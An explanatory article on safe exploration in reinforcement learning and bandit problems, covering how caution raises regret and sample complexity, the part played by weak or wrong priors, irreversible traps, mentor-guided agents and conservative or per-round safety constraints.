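# What caution costs in learning speed when little is known about the hazards

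## Safe exploration and how its cost is measured

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while staying within a safety limit throughout the learning. It is studied in machine learning and control engineering, and it matters when a system learns by acting in the real world and a bad trial could break equipment or hurt someone. The usual examples are robots, industrial machinery, driverless cars and the automatic adjustment of medical treatment. A system that tries only what it can show to be safe usually learns more slowly than one that tries whatever looks promising. The difference depends largely on what the cautious system knew about the hazards at the start.

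### Learning by trial and error

Most research on the subject uses the framework of reinforcement learning. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic cycle. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings, such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs. It then picks an action, such as a motor command or a treatment, and receives a number called the reward, which is higher when things go better. The state changes and the cycle starts again. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and the learner looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Since it does not know at first what its actions do, it has to explore, which means trying unfamiliar actions to learn their consequences instead of repeating the best action found so far.

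Suppose an operator wants to pump as much water as the pump's casing can withstand. The action is the speed setting, the reward is the volume pumped per hour, and the hazard is strain on the casing, which must stay below a limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) describe the tuning of industrial controllers in similar terms in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. Each trial runs the real plant for a while with a new setting, which takes time and causes wear. The measurements are noisy, and usually nobody knows beforehand whether a setting is safe.

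The learner's prior is what it assumes about rewards and hazards before its first trial. These assumptions may come from physics, a simulator, old records or a general belief, such as that strain changes smoothly with speed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the prior as the set of all models of the environment that are plausible at the start, for instance every model within a stated distance of a simulator's predictions. A cautious learner applies pessimism, which means treating whatever is uncertain as being as bad as the evidence allows. It accepts a policy only if the policy stays within the limit under every model in the set.

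As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. Most methods therefore require a safe starting set, meaning some actions or settings known to be safe before learning begins, and expand from there. Others require a fallback policy, a cautious policy known to be safe, which the learner can return to when it reaches a situation that may be unsafe.

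### What the limit applies to

Researchers in reinforcement learning have traditionally judged the final policy and overlooked how the learner behaves during training, as *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. A good deal of work on safe reinforcement learning does the same. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sorted several dozen algorithms by whether their safety guarantee holds during training or only after training has converged. Among the algorithms that learn from live trials and limit the expected total cost, they found just one with a guarantee during training. The difference hardly matters for a learner in a simulator, but it matters a great deal for the pump, because the casing could crack during training even if the final policy is safe.

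Limits also differ in whether they apply to each step or to a whole run. The standard model, the constrained Markov decision process (MDP), gives every step a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep under a limit. "Cost" here means harm, such as strain, not the learning speed lost to caution. In the most common version, the limit applies to a policy's expected total cost over a whole run, so mild steps can offset harsh ones and a single run can exceed the limit by chance. If the strain limit is 10, a pump that runs at 12 for one hour and 8 for the next satisfies a limit on average strain but breaks a limit on every action. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) considers whole-run limits suitable for things like energy consumption, and calls per-step limits indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

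A violation is a breach of the safety limit, either by a single action or by a policy's average cost, and a count of violations is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the mean cost of the action at each step and add up only the excesses, so later restraint does not offset earlier violations. Noise can still push a single outcome past this limit. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the cost that actually occurs, with a stated probability of failure, so the learner must allow for the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Stricter limits usually reduce reward more. Wachi and his co-authors observe that requiring safety with certainty, rather than on average, tends to produce more safety and less reward.

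### Four kinds of cost

Caution can cost a learner more trials, more regret, a worse final result, and computation or outside help.

The most obvious measure is sample complexity, the number of trials needed to find a nearly best policy. It is substantial even without a safety limit. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per trial, Steier puts it at roughly SAH³/ε² trials, leaving out logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. A safety limit tends to increase this number. In hardware tuning, according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), more conservative settings reduce violations but typically require more evaluations. On a physical machine, each evaluation takes time, equipment, energy and often human effort (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026).

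Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy from the start. Over N attempts it is

R(N) = Σ [ J(π⋆) − J(πₙ) ], summed over n = 1, 2, …, N,

where πₙ is the policy used in attempt n, J is the expected reward of a policy, and π⋆ is the best policy that respects the limit. Suppose the best safe speed moves 100 cubic metres an hour. A cautious learner that spends 20 hours at 80 cubic metres and 10 hours at 90 before finding that speed has a regret of 20 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 500 cubic metres. A bolder one that gets there in five hours, averaging 90, has a regret of 50. The difference, 450 cubic metres, is what caution cost.

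But regret does not measure safety violations, so they need to be measured separately. If the bold learner runs for an hour at an unsafe speed that moves 120 cubic metres, the formula subtracts 20 from its regret. Wendl and colleagues deal with this by requiring every πₙ to respect the limit. Without some such condition, low regret is no evidence of safety. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves this for a simple control problem. In that problem, regret can grow as slowly as one likes while the system's worst excursion has no bound, and the controller with the smallest possible worst excursion has regret that rises in proportion to time under one standard way of scoring.

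A learner may also never reach the best safe policy, however long it continues. Suppose the pump resonates dangerously at middling speeds and runs smoothly again above them. A learner that starts slow and raises the speed in small, certified steps stops below the resonance and never finds the good speeds above it. Vignola and colleagues' theorem covers cases where the safe policies may form separate regions, but it guarantees a nearly best policy only within the region that the learner can reach from its starting set through safe policies. Even if the learner finds the best reachable policy, its regret measured against the best safe policy keeps growing for as long as the pump runs.

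The remaining burden is computing and human work. Vignola and colleagues test each candidate policy on a finite number of simulated versions of the unknown system. Using more versions takes more computing but permits a smaller safety margin, so the policy can be less conservative. Their method also assumes that something returns the system to its starting position after each attempt, and in practice a person often does this. Supervisors, emergency stops and the work of building a simulator add to the burden. A method can seem to need few resources in trials because people did some of this work beforehand to make it safe.

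Caution does not always slow learning. Zuo and colleagues show that a safety limit can make rewards easier to learn when it rules out the branches where outcomes vary most. However, the learner needs additional trials to discover which actions the limit rules out.

### Why small margins are expensive

Most of the results on trial numbers use the same basic statistics, which the pump illustrates. If each strain reading equals the true strain plus an independent, normally distributed error with a known standard deviation of 2, the average of n readings has a standard error of 2/√n. To show with 95% one-sided confidence that the strain is below the limit, the average must be at least 1.645 standard errors below it, because a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean only 5% of the time.

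The safety margin is the distance between the setting's cost, here its strain, and the safety limit. If the average comes out at the true strain, the number of readings has to satisfy

n ≥ (1.645 × 2 / margin)².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of readings needed. A margin of 1 requires 11 readings (10.8 rounded up), a margin of 0.5 requires 44 (43.3 rounded up), and a margin of 0.1 requires 1,083.

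These figures are optimistic because the average is as likely to land above the true strain as below it. With a margin of 1, 11 readings clear a setting only about half the time, and an operator who wants an 80% chance of clearing it needs about 25. The number rises further if the errors are correlated, if the operator also has to estimate the noise level, or if the operator checks after every reading and stops at the first pass. When the errors are independent and of known size, halving the margin still quadruples the number of readings needed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of that number.

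The same inverse-square rule applies to recognizing unsafe actions. In the analysis by Zuo and colleagues, the number of times a learner must try an action before ruling it out grows as 1/(excess over the limit)², and they prove for a simple family of problems that no reliable test can avoid this growth. Slightly unsafe actions therefore take more trials to detect. Some actions are harmless in themselves but lead, with some small probability p, to a state from which no safe course remains. Ruling these out takes a further 1/p times as many trials, or a hundred times as many if p is 1 in 100.

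The pump calculation leaves out the risk of taking the readings. To take 11 readings at a new speed, the operator has to run the pump at that speed, and if it is unsafe, damage may occur during the first reading. A safe learner has to judge the new speed from readings at speeds it already trusts, and that inference depends on the prior.

### Weak priors and wrong priors

Suppose readings at the current speed have established a margin of 1, after allowing for noise. Engineers who know that strain rises by at most 0.5 per step of the speed dial can go up two steps at once. Engineers who know only that it rises by at most 2 per step can go up half a step before they must take readings again. Their prior is weak because it leaves open a wide range of possible hazards. If strain actually rises by 0.4 per step, both groups stay safe, but the second is slower. The second group may also get stuck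 if the dial has only whole steps, because it then needs a margin of 2 to move at all. If the true margin is 1.5, more readings cannot establish a margin of 2.

A prior is wrong when it confidently rules out hazards that exist. Suppose the engineers believe that strain rises by at most 0.5 per step, when it actually rises by 2. If they raise the speed by two steps, strain rises by 4, and a pump with a true margin of 1 ends up 3 over its limit. Their readings at the old speed and their arithmetic were correct, so the error came from the prior.

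Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran simulations of SafeOpt, a well-known tuning algorithm. SafeOpt starts with a set of safe settings and extends it using a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve. The user has to supply a bound on how irregular the curve can be. With the correct bound, none of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. With a bound that was too low, 1,338 did, although the algorithm was set to a failure rate of 1%, or about 100 runs. A bound that is far too high can leave the algorithm "stuck", unable to certify any further settings as safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, likewise note that too low a bound may lead to unsafe experiments, and too high a bound to overcautious exploration and early stopping.

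A weak prior mainly slows learning, while a wrong prior mainly makes it less safe. New data gradually narrow a weak prior, but they correct a wrong one less reliably, because the learner calculates its confidence from the same false assumption, and the first evidence against that assumption may be an accident. The obvious protection is to assume less, which replaces a prior that might be wrong with a weak one, so learning takes longer.

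To judge what caution costs in a particular case, one has to know what the prior was, where it came from, how learning changes as the prior becomes vaguer, and what happens if the prior is false. One also has to know what the cost was, whether in trials, regret, a worse final policy, or the computing and human help that the trial count leaves out.

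## Irreversible hazards that give no warning

The pump's engineers could judge a new speed from strain readings at speeds they already trusted. Some hazards can't be judged this way. A trap is an action whose harm can't be undone, and in the worst case, nothing the learner can safely observe distinguishes it from a harmless action. The learner then has only its prior to go on, and if the prior is weak, caution can delay learning by more than any fixed amount.

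### Two levers

Suppose a learner pulls one of a machine's two levers at each step. The learner knows that lever A is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. Lever B's effect depends on which of two possible worlds the learner is in. In the safe world, B gives a reward of 1 per pull. In the deadly world, the first pull of B destroys the machine, and the learner gets no reward from then on. Because A gives the same reward in both worlds, the learner can't tell them apart until it pulls B.

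If a learner first pulls B at step k of a T-step run, its regret in the safe world is 0.5(k − 1), because it earned 0.5 instead of 1 on each earlier step. In the deadly world its regret is 0.5(T − k + 1), the reward it would have earned by pulling A from step k onward. The two regrets add up to 0.5T for every k. The sum is the same for a learner that never pulls B, which has a regret of 0.5T in the safe world and none in the deadly one. Choosing k at random doesn't change the sum of the expected regrets, because the choice can't depend on which world the learner is in. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least T/4 in at least one of the two worlds. This minimum is 250 for a run of 1,000 steps, and it doubles when the length of the run doubles.

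*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a harsher version without lever A. One action gives a reward of 1 forever, the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the learner does not know which is which. Again, every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of the two worlds. A known safe action makes survival possible but gives the learner no information about the other action.

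Let p be the learner's prior probability that it is in the deadly world, and let δ be the highest risk of destruction that its operators permit on any pull. If p is no greater than δ, the learner can pull B at once and find out which world it is in. If p is greater than δ, it has to pull A. Pulling A gives no information about B, so p never changes and B stays forbidden. With p at 2% and δ at 1%, the expected regret is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 a step, or 490 over 1,000 steps and 490,000 over a million. If p were 1% instead, the learner could pull B at once, and caution would add no regret.

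The operators could instead apply the limit to the learner's whole plan and let the learner choose at random at the start, pulling B with probability δ/p, here one half. That would roughly halve the expected regret, but the regret would still grow in proportion to time.

A learner that only maximises expected reward pulls B whenever p is below 0.5, because pulling B at once is worth (1 − p)T on average and never pulling it is worth 0.5T. At p = 0.4, it averages 0.6 a step instead of 0.5, but destroys the machine in 40% of cases. Its designers could subtract a penalty for destruction, but reproducing a 1% risk limit would require a penalty of 49T, which is 49 times the most the learner could earn in the entire run.

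Maximising expected reward also does not ensure that the learner ever finds the better action. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 for ever. Under the paper's prior, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, however, the chance that it will ever yield a reward is only 1 in 103, and a learner that discounts the future by 10% a step does better never to try it again. The learner stops because another test would give up more reward than it is likely to gain, not because of any trap.

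### Exploring only where return is possible

Many guarantees for exploration assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, which rules out traps. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored to any reasonable extent. They therefore restrict the learner to policies that keep return possible and, among those, favor the ones that explore most. To keep the computation manageable, their algorithm searches only some of the policies that meet this restriction, so its exploration is safe but may not be the best available. In experiments that included exploring Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

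Being able to return is not enough to ensure safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a crater and a hill. A version that checked only whether it could return treated every place as reachable, including the crater. Another, which checked only whether the next place was safe, soon drove to a spot with no safe path onwards. With both checks, the rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. It also avoided some safe ground near the crater's edge because it had too little data to classify it.

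Both checks rely on knowledge that the learner with two levers doesn't have. The rover's statistical model assumes that nearby ground is similar, so the slope under the rover is evidence about the slope ahead. The learner has no such evidence about lever B, so a rule that requires return to be possible permanently forbids pulling it.

### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

Cohen and colleagues prove that no learner, however clever, can explore everything and still survive if its prior rules out no environment a computer could simulate, which is about as weak as a prior can be. They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in every such environment they eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they have reached. This standard is so lenient that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because nobody could do better from there.

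The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose an agent tries one only finitely many times. Some possible environment matches all its experience so far, but would give the highest possible reward for ever after one more try. An agent that never makes that try falls short in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. This step assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward for ever, which the paper calls the "No Heaven" assumption. Without it, the agent might have good reason to stop looking.

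If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that destroys it with probability at least ε, it takes infinitely many of them, and its chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this bound is 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed, unless it first loses the ability to cause its own destruction. The paper counts this loss as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world, because it implies a severe loss of ability in general.

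The theorem shows that a better exploration algorithm would not solve the lever problem. It does not establish how soon the disaster comes.

### Learning from a mentor

The alternative is to get the missing knowledge from a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for the learner when asked. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to its mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

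The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed about 7% of its steps to the mentor. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee does not rule out disaster when Mentee acts on its own beliefs and those beliefs generalise badly.

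*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness by making the agent pessimistic. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. In the lever problem with β at 95%, the agent ignores a deadly world to which it gives a 4% chance but refuses to pull B if the chance is 6%, so 1 − β serves the same purpose as the risk limit δ. When the mentor might do much better than this cautious policy, the agent sometimes lets the mentor choose.

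The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its requests become increasingly rare. The designers can choose a class of events in advance and, for any event in it, set β so that, with probability as high as they like, the agent never causes that event for the first time, even if they can't describe the event. But the models the agent considers must include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and the calculations are in general intractable.

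Kosoy makes stronger assumptions and obtains a rate as well as an eventual guarantee. The assumptions are that there are finitely many states and hypotheses, and that the advisor never enters a trap and always takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers; otherwise it delegates to the advisor. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps these are 1,000 and 10, but both must be multiplied by factors that rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. So a few pieces of advice can replace a lot of prior knowledge if the list of hypotheses is short and includes the true one.

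### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

In most real settings, the learner never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to decide when old advice applies to a new case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base this decision on how similar the situations are. At each of T steps, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff for each step is the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is its probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to go to zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps.

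The similarity assumption, which they call local generalization, describes each situation by n numbers, so that any two situations are some distance apart. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one,

| μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. In other words, advice given for a similar case is nearly as safe as fresh advice, and it gets less reliable as the cases grow further apart.

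The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability it asks the mentor, whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
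3. It finds the most similar situation on record in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even that situation is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and records it. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The distance check limits the danger of each departure to L times the threshold. With a threshold that shrinks at the right rate as T grows, the bounds for a choice between two actions are, up to constant factors,

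regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

requests: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ).

Here d measures how varied the mentor's possible policies are, D is the greatest distance between any two situations in the run, and σ is larger when situations are spread more evenly. The agent does not need to know L or observe any payoffs.

The number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, but often only slightly. If we count only the power of T and ignore the other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 requests when one number describes a situation, and about 720,000 when it takes ten. These figures therefore show only how the bound scales. Caution now takes up the mentor's time instead of reducing the agent's reward, and in complicated settings the theorem allows the agent to ask on most steps for a very long time.

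### When advice does not carry over

Without the similarity assumption, the guarantee fails even for very simple mentors. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the range of situations into many equal sections. The right action is 1 in one randomly chosen section and 0 in all the others, and any mistake is fatal. Advice about one section shows the learner only whether that section is the special one.

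Take a run of a million steps with at most 1,000 requests. The proof then uses about 31,600 sections, each of which works like another lever B. The agent has at most a 3% chance of asking in the special section, but situations fall there about 32 times during the run. An agent that plays 0 wherever it has no advice causes a catastrophe there, and one that tries 1 somewhere will almost certainly do so in the wrong section. As T grows, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 for any algorithm whose number of requests grows more slowly than T, even though the mentor would never cause one.

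The similarity assumption is not enough on its own either. If the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often, an adversary can give every small section of the input space its own right action. Each wrong guess is then only slightly dangerous because of the similarity assumption, but the agent guesses so often that the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe. The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal.

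In the 2024 model the agent only has to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets actions change which situations come next, with no resets. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total reward, so an agent that falls into a trap at the start keeps adding to its regret for the whole run. The proof splits regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent is in. An agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both small. Regret and the number of requests for help each grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). By the same rough calculation as before, a million steps then take about 32,000 requests when each situation is described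 by one number and 530,000 when it is described by ten.

A mistaken belief about similarity is a wrong prior, and it can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would confidently apply the wrong advice. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has built one. The agent can also repeat the mentor's errors, since it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of requests.

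### Hazards that do give warning

One objection is that real hazards are seldom like lever B. Machines rattle before they break, and drivers have near misses before they crash. This is a strong objection, because even faint warnings greatly change the trade-off between caution and learning speed.

Suppose the learner can nudge lever B without pulling it. A nudge takes one step, earns no reward and is harmless. It produces a rattle 20% of the time in the deadly world and never in the safe world. Each nudge without a rattle multiplies the odds of the deadly world by 0.8. Starting from p = 2%, four such nudges bring the probability below 1%, and fourteen bring it below 0.1%. The learner therefore gives up a total of 4 or 14 units of reward in the safe world, instead of half a unit at every step forever.

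The calculation depends on the belief that deadly levers rattle. If lever B would stay silent even if it were deadly, fourteen silent nudges are no evidence that it is safe. The learner then pulls B believing that the risk is below 0.1% when it is still 2%.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can rely on harm increasing gradually. At each step, the learner either follows a policy that works in familiar situations or abstains, which has a payoff of 0. Following the policy has a payoff of at most 1 and can do unlimited damage, but the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Over T steps, the algorithm always abstains in situations farther than ln T from familiar ones, a distance of about 14 for a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each cell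 until the results show that the policy does harm there. These mistakes can be bad, but their size is limited, and the learner can tolerate them for the information they provide. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret grows more slowly than T.

Abstaining in remote situations still forfeits a lot of reward when those situations are common. If the share of situations beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, about 7% of a million steps lie outside the trusted region, and the learner gives up any reward it could have gained there. If every situation is remote, the learner faces the lever problem again. The policy might yield a reward of 1 or do enormous damage, and the learner has no safe way to find out which. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm avoids regret proportional to time in this case. They also show that acting boldly can be worse, because a learner that acts on the first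 step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is can have infinite expected regret if remote situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

Some hazards that engineers call irreversible can be undone with human help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider cases such as a robot arm that pushes an object off the table and needs a person to put it back. Their simulated agents learned to recognise and avoid such states, and asked for help when they entered one. They needed fewer trials and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. An agent can learn this way only because it survives the mistake. Plaut and colleagues leave open the corresponding problem for fatal hazards. Their model does not include experiences such as serious food poisoning, which makes a person more careful afterwards.

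Most practical methods of safe exploration depend on warning. Tuning a machine safely requires strain or error to change smoothly enough that trusted settings help predict how nearby ones will behave. To learn under an unknown safety limit, the learner must be able to measure harm while it is still tolerable, and a robot with a cautious fallback policy has to notice danger while it can still switch. Priors from earlier tasks and recorded data can also provide warning if someone has already met the hazard or a milder form of it. A firm whose worst accident would be irreversible and unprecedented has none of these warnings. The less it knows at the start, the closer its position is to that of the learner facing lever B.

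## Repeated choices under an unknown safety limit

The learner facing lever B could find out whether it was safe only by pulling it. In many practical problems, however, trials the learner knows to be safe give it evidence about untried options, or build up a surplus that can offset losses from trying them. For such problems, researchers have worked out how much a safety limit adds to regret and how much of that increase comes from the prior.

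Most of their results concern bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner chooses among several options over many rounds. Each option's payoff varies randomly around a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds.

Even without a safety limit, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T in the worst case. If two options differ by g in average payoff, telling them apart takes about 1/g² trials. Each trial of the worse option adds g to the regret, for a total of about 1/g. If the run is too short to tell them apart, the regret is at most gT. The worst case is where these two amounts are equal, at g = 1/√T, and the regret is then about √T. For a million rounds this is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

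A standard algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound") comes close to this rate. It calculates a range of plausible averages for each option and chooses the option whose range reaches highest, an approach known as optimism. An option's range narrows each time the algorithm tries it, so the algorithm soon stops choosing options that are clearly worse.

### Paying for trials out of a surplus

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new designs for its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Its current design is the default. If r₀ is the default's average payoff per round and α is the share that the company can afford to lose, the safety condition is

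total expected payoff after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × r₀ × t, for every t.

Each round with the default yields r₀, while the condition requires only (1 − α)r₀, so the company gains a surplus of αr₀. If r₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%, each such round adds 0.05 to the surplus. A trial of a worthless design uses up 0.45, so the company needs nine rounds with the default to build up enough surplus for one such trial. A design with an average payoff of 0.4 uses up only 0.05, and any design with an average payoff above 0.45 adds to the surplus, even if it is slightly worse than the default.

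Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the option that UCB would choose and estimates the surplus that would remain after choosing it, using the lowest plausible average for every new design. If the estimate is not negative, the algorithm chooses that option. Otherwise, it uses the default. At the start, the lowest plausible average for a new design is zero, so with α at 10% the algorithm uses the default nine times and tries something new in the tenth round. As data accumulate, the lowest plausible averages rise and the algorithm stops counting earlier trials as total losses, which leaves more surplus for new ones.

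A simpler method is to use the default until the surplus covers the worst losses that UCB could make, and only then start exploring. This is much more expensive. With four new designs and a million rounds, UCB's ordinary regret is about √(4 × 1,000,000) = 2,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Saving up first can multiply this by 1/(αr₀), or 20, to give 40,000. For Conservative UCB with K new designs, the bound is roughly

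√(KT) + K/(αr₀),

which is 2,000 + 80 in this example. The safety condition adds a nearly fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, over long enough runs, no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below the larger of these two terms, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This holds even if the learner knows r₀ and has to meet the condition only at the end of the run. The safety term is small in the example because an allowed loss of 10% permits many trials. If the company could accept a loss of only 0.1%, the term would be 8,000, four times the ordinary regret. Caution adds less regret in easier cases, such as when the default is nearly the best option and the new designs are clearly worse, because the learner rules them out quickly and loses little by using the default in the meantime.

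The result changes if the learner's total loss compared with the default must stay within a fixed amount, however long the run. The learner can then run only a limited number of trials, which may be too few to identify a better option. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), a learner that sees only the payoffs of its own choices and keeps its loss against a single default below a constant has worst-case regret that grows in proportion to time.

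### When the default's value is unknown

A new company may lack the sales records needed to know r₀ well. In that case, Wu and colleagues estimate r₀ from the rounds in which the learner used the default. To be cautious, they set the required total using the highest value of r₀ consistent with the data. The regret bound keeps the same order, and the constant in its main safety term rises only from 6 to 7.

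They tested both versions in simulations with a default whose average reward was 0.5, one design that averaged 0.6 and three that averaged 0.4. Each data point is an average of about 4,000 runs. Not knowing r₀ made relatively little difference. With α at 10%, the conservative algorithm's average regret eventually came close to UCB's. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to options described by numerical features, and also uses the data from default rounds when the default's value is unknown.

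A weak prior about the default slows learning only a little, because the safety condition compares the learner with the default itself. Using the default is therefore safe whatever its value, so the learner can measure that value any number of times.

Wu and colleagues also drop the assumption that average payoffs stay fixed. They consider an adversary that chooses the new designs' payoffs in each round while the default's payoff stays constant. Their bound on the additional regret then grows as K/(αr₀)², which is 1,600 in the example instead of 80. They leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce it. For a related adversarial problem, *Prudent-Banker* (2026) shows that requiring safety relative to a baseline multiplies the √T term by a factor that no algorithm can avoid, whether feedback is immediate or delayed.

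### A limit that applies in every round

A surplus does not help when a single bad round can do serious harm. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) therefore studies a limit that the learner must respect in every round without knowing exactly where it lies. In one example, a power company manages customers' demand to reduce its costs and must always keep the grid within its operating limits.

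In their model an action x is a list of d numbers, such as the positions of d dials. The learner wants to keep its losses low, and the average loss is θ·x, meaning that each unit of dial i adds θᵢ to the loss. The learner doesn't know θ. The harm depends on the same unknown numbers:

harm of x = θ·(Bx) ≤ c.

Here c is the safety limit and B is a known matrix that turns one list of dial positions into another. Setting every dial to zero causes no harm. After each round the learner sees a noisy measurement of the loss, but not the harm. The learner assumes from the start that θ, viewed as an arrow in d dimensions, has length at most S.

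Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works as follows:

1. For the first T′ rounds, it picks actions at random from a small region that is safe for every θ of length S or less.
2. It estimates θ from the observed losses and forms a confidence set around the estimate, which contains the true θ with high probability.
3. It keeps only those actions that respect the limit for every θ in the confidence set. These actions form a shrunken version of the true safe set.
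4. From this shrunken set, it chooses the action that could have the lowest loss under any θ in the confidence set.
5. It observes the loss, updates its estimate and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run ends.

The algorithm is thus pessimistic about harm and optimistic about loss. Optimism works well in an ordinary bandit problem because the best action is always available. Here the shrunken set may exclude the best safe action, and in every round when it does, the learner does worse than it could, even if it picks the best action left. Amani and colleagues call this additional loss the "regret of safety".

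### The best action's distance from the limit

The regret of safety depends on Δ, the gap between the safety limit and the harm of the best safe action. Suppose first that Δ is positive and known to the learner. Once the learner can estimate harm to within Δ, the shrunken set contains the best action and the regret of safety disappears. By the inverse-square rule, this takes a random phase of about 1/Δ² rounds, multiplied by factors that grow logarithmically with T. After that, Safe-LUCB performs like an algorithm without a safety limit, and its regret grows as √T. Known lower bounds for the problem without a limit rule out a better rate.

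If Δ is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and the shrunken set may never quite reach it. After T′ random rounds, the error in the harm estimates is about 1/√T′, and each later round can lose about that much. The bound on the total is therefore roughly

T′ + T/√T′.

Over a million rounds, a random phase of 1,000 rounds gives a regret bound of 1,000 + 31,600, one of 10,000 gives 10,000 + 10,000, and one of 100,000 gives 100,000 + 3,200. The 10,000-round phase is close to the minimum. The best length and the regret bound both grow as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 with a known positive Δ and 10,000 when Δ is zero. Over a billion rounds, the figures are about 32,000 and 1,000,000.

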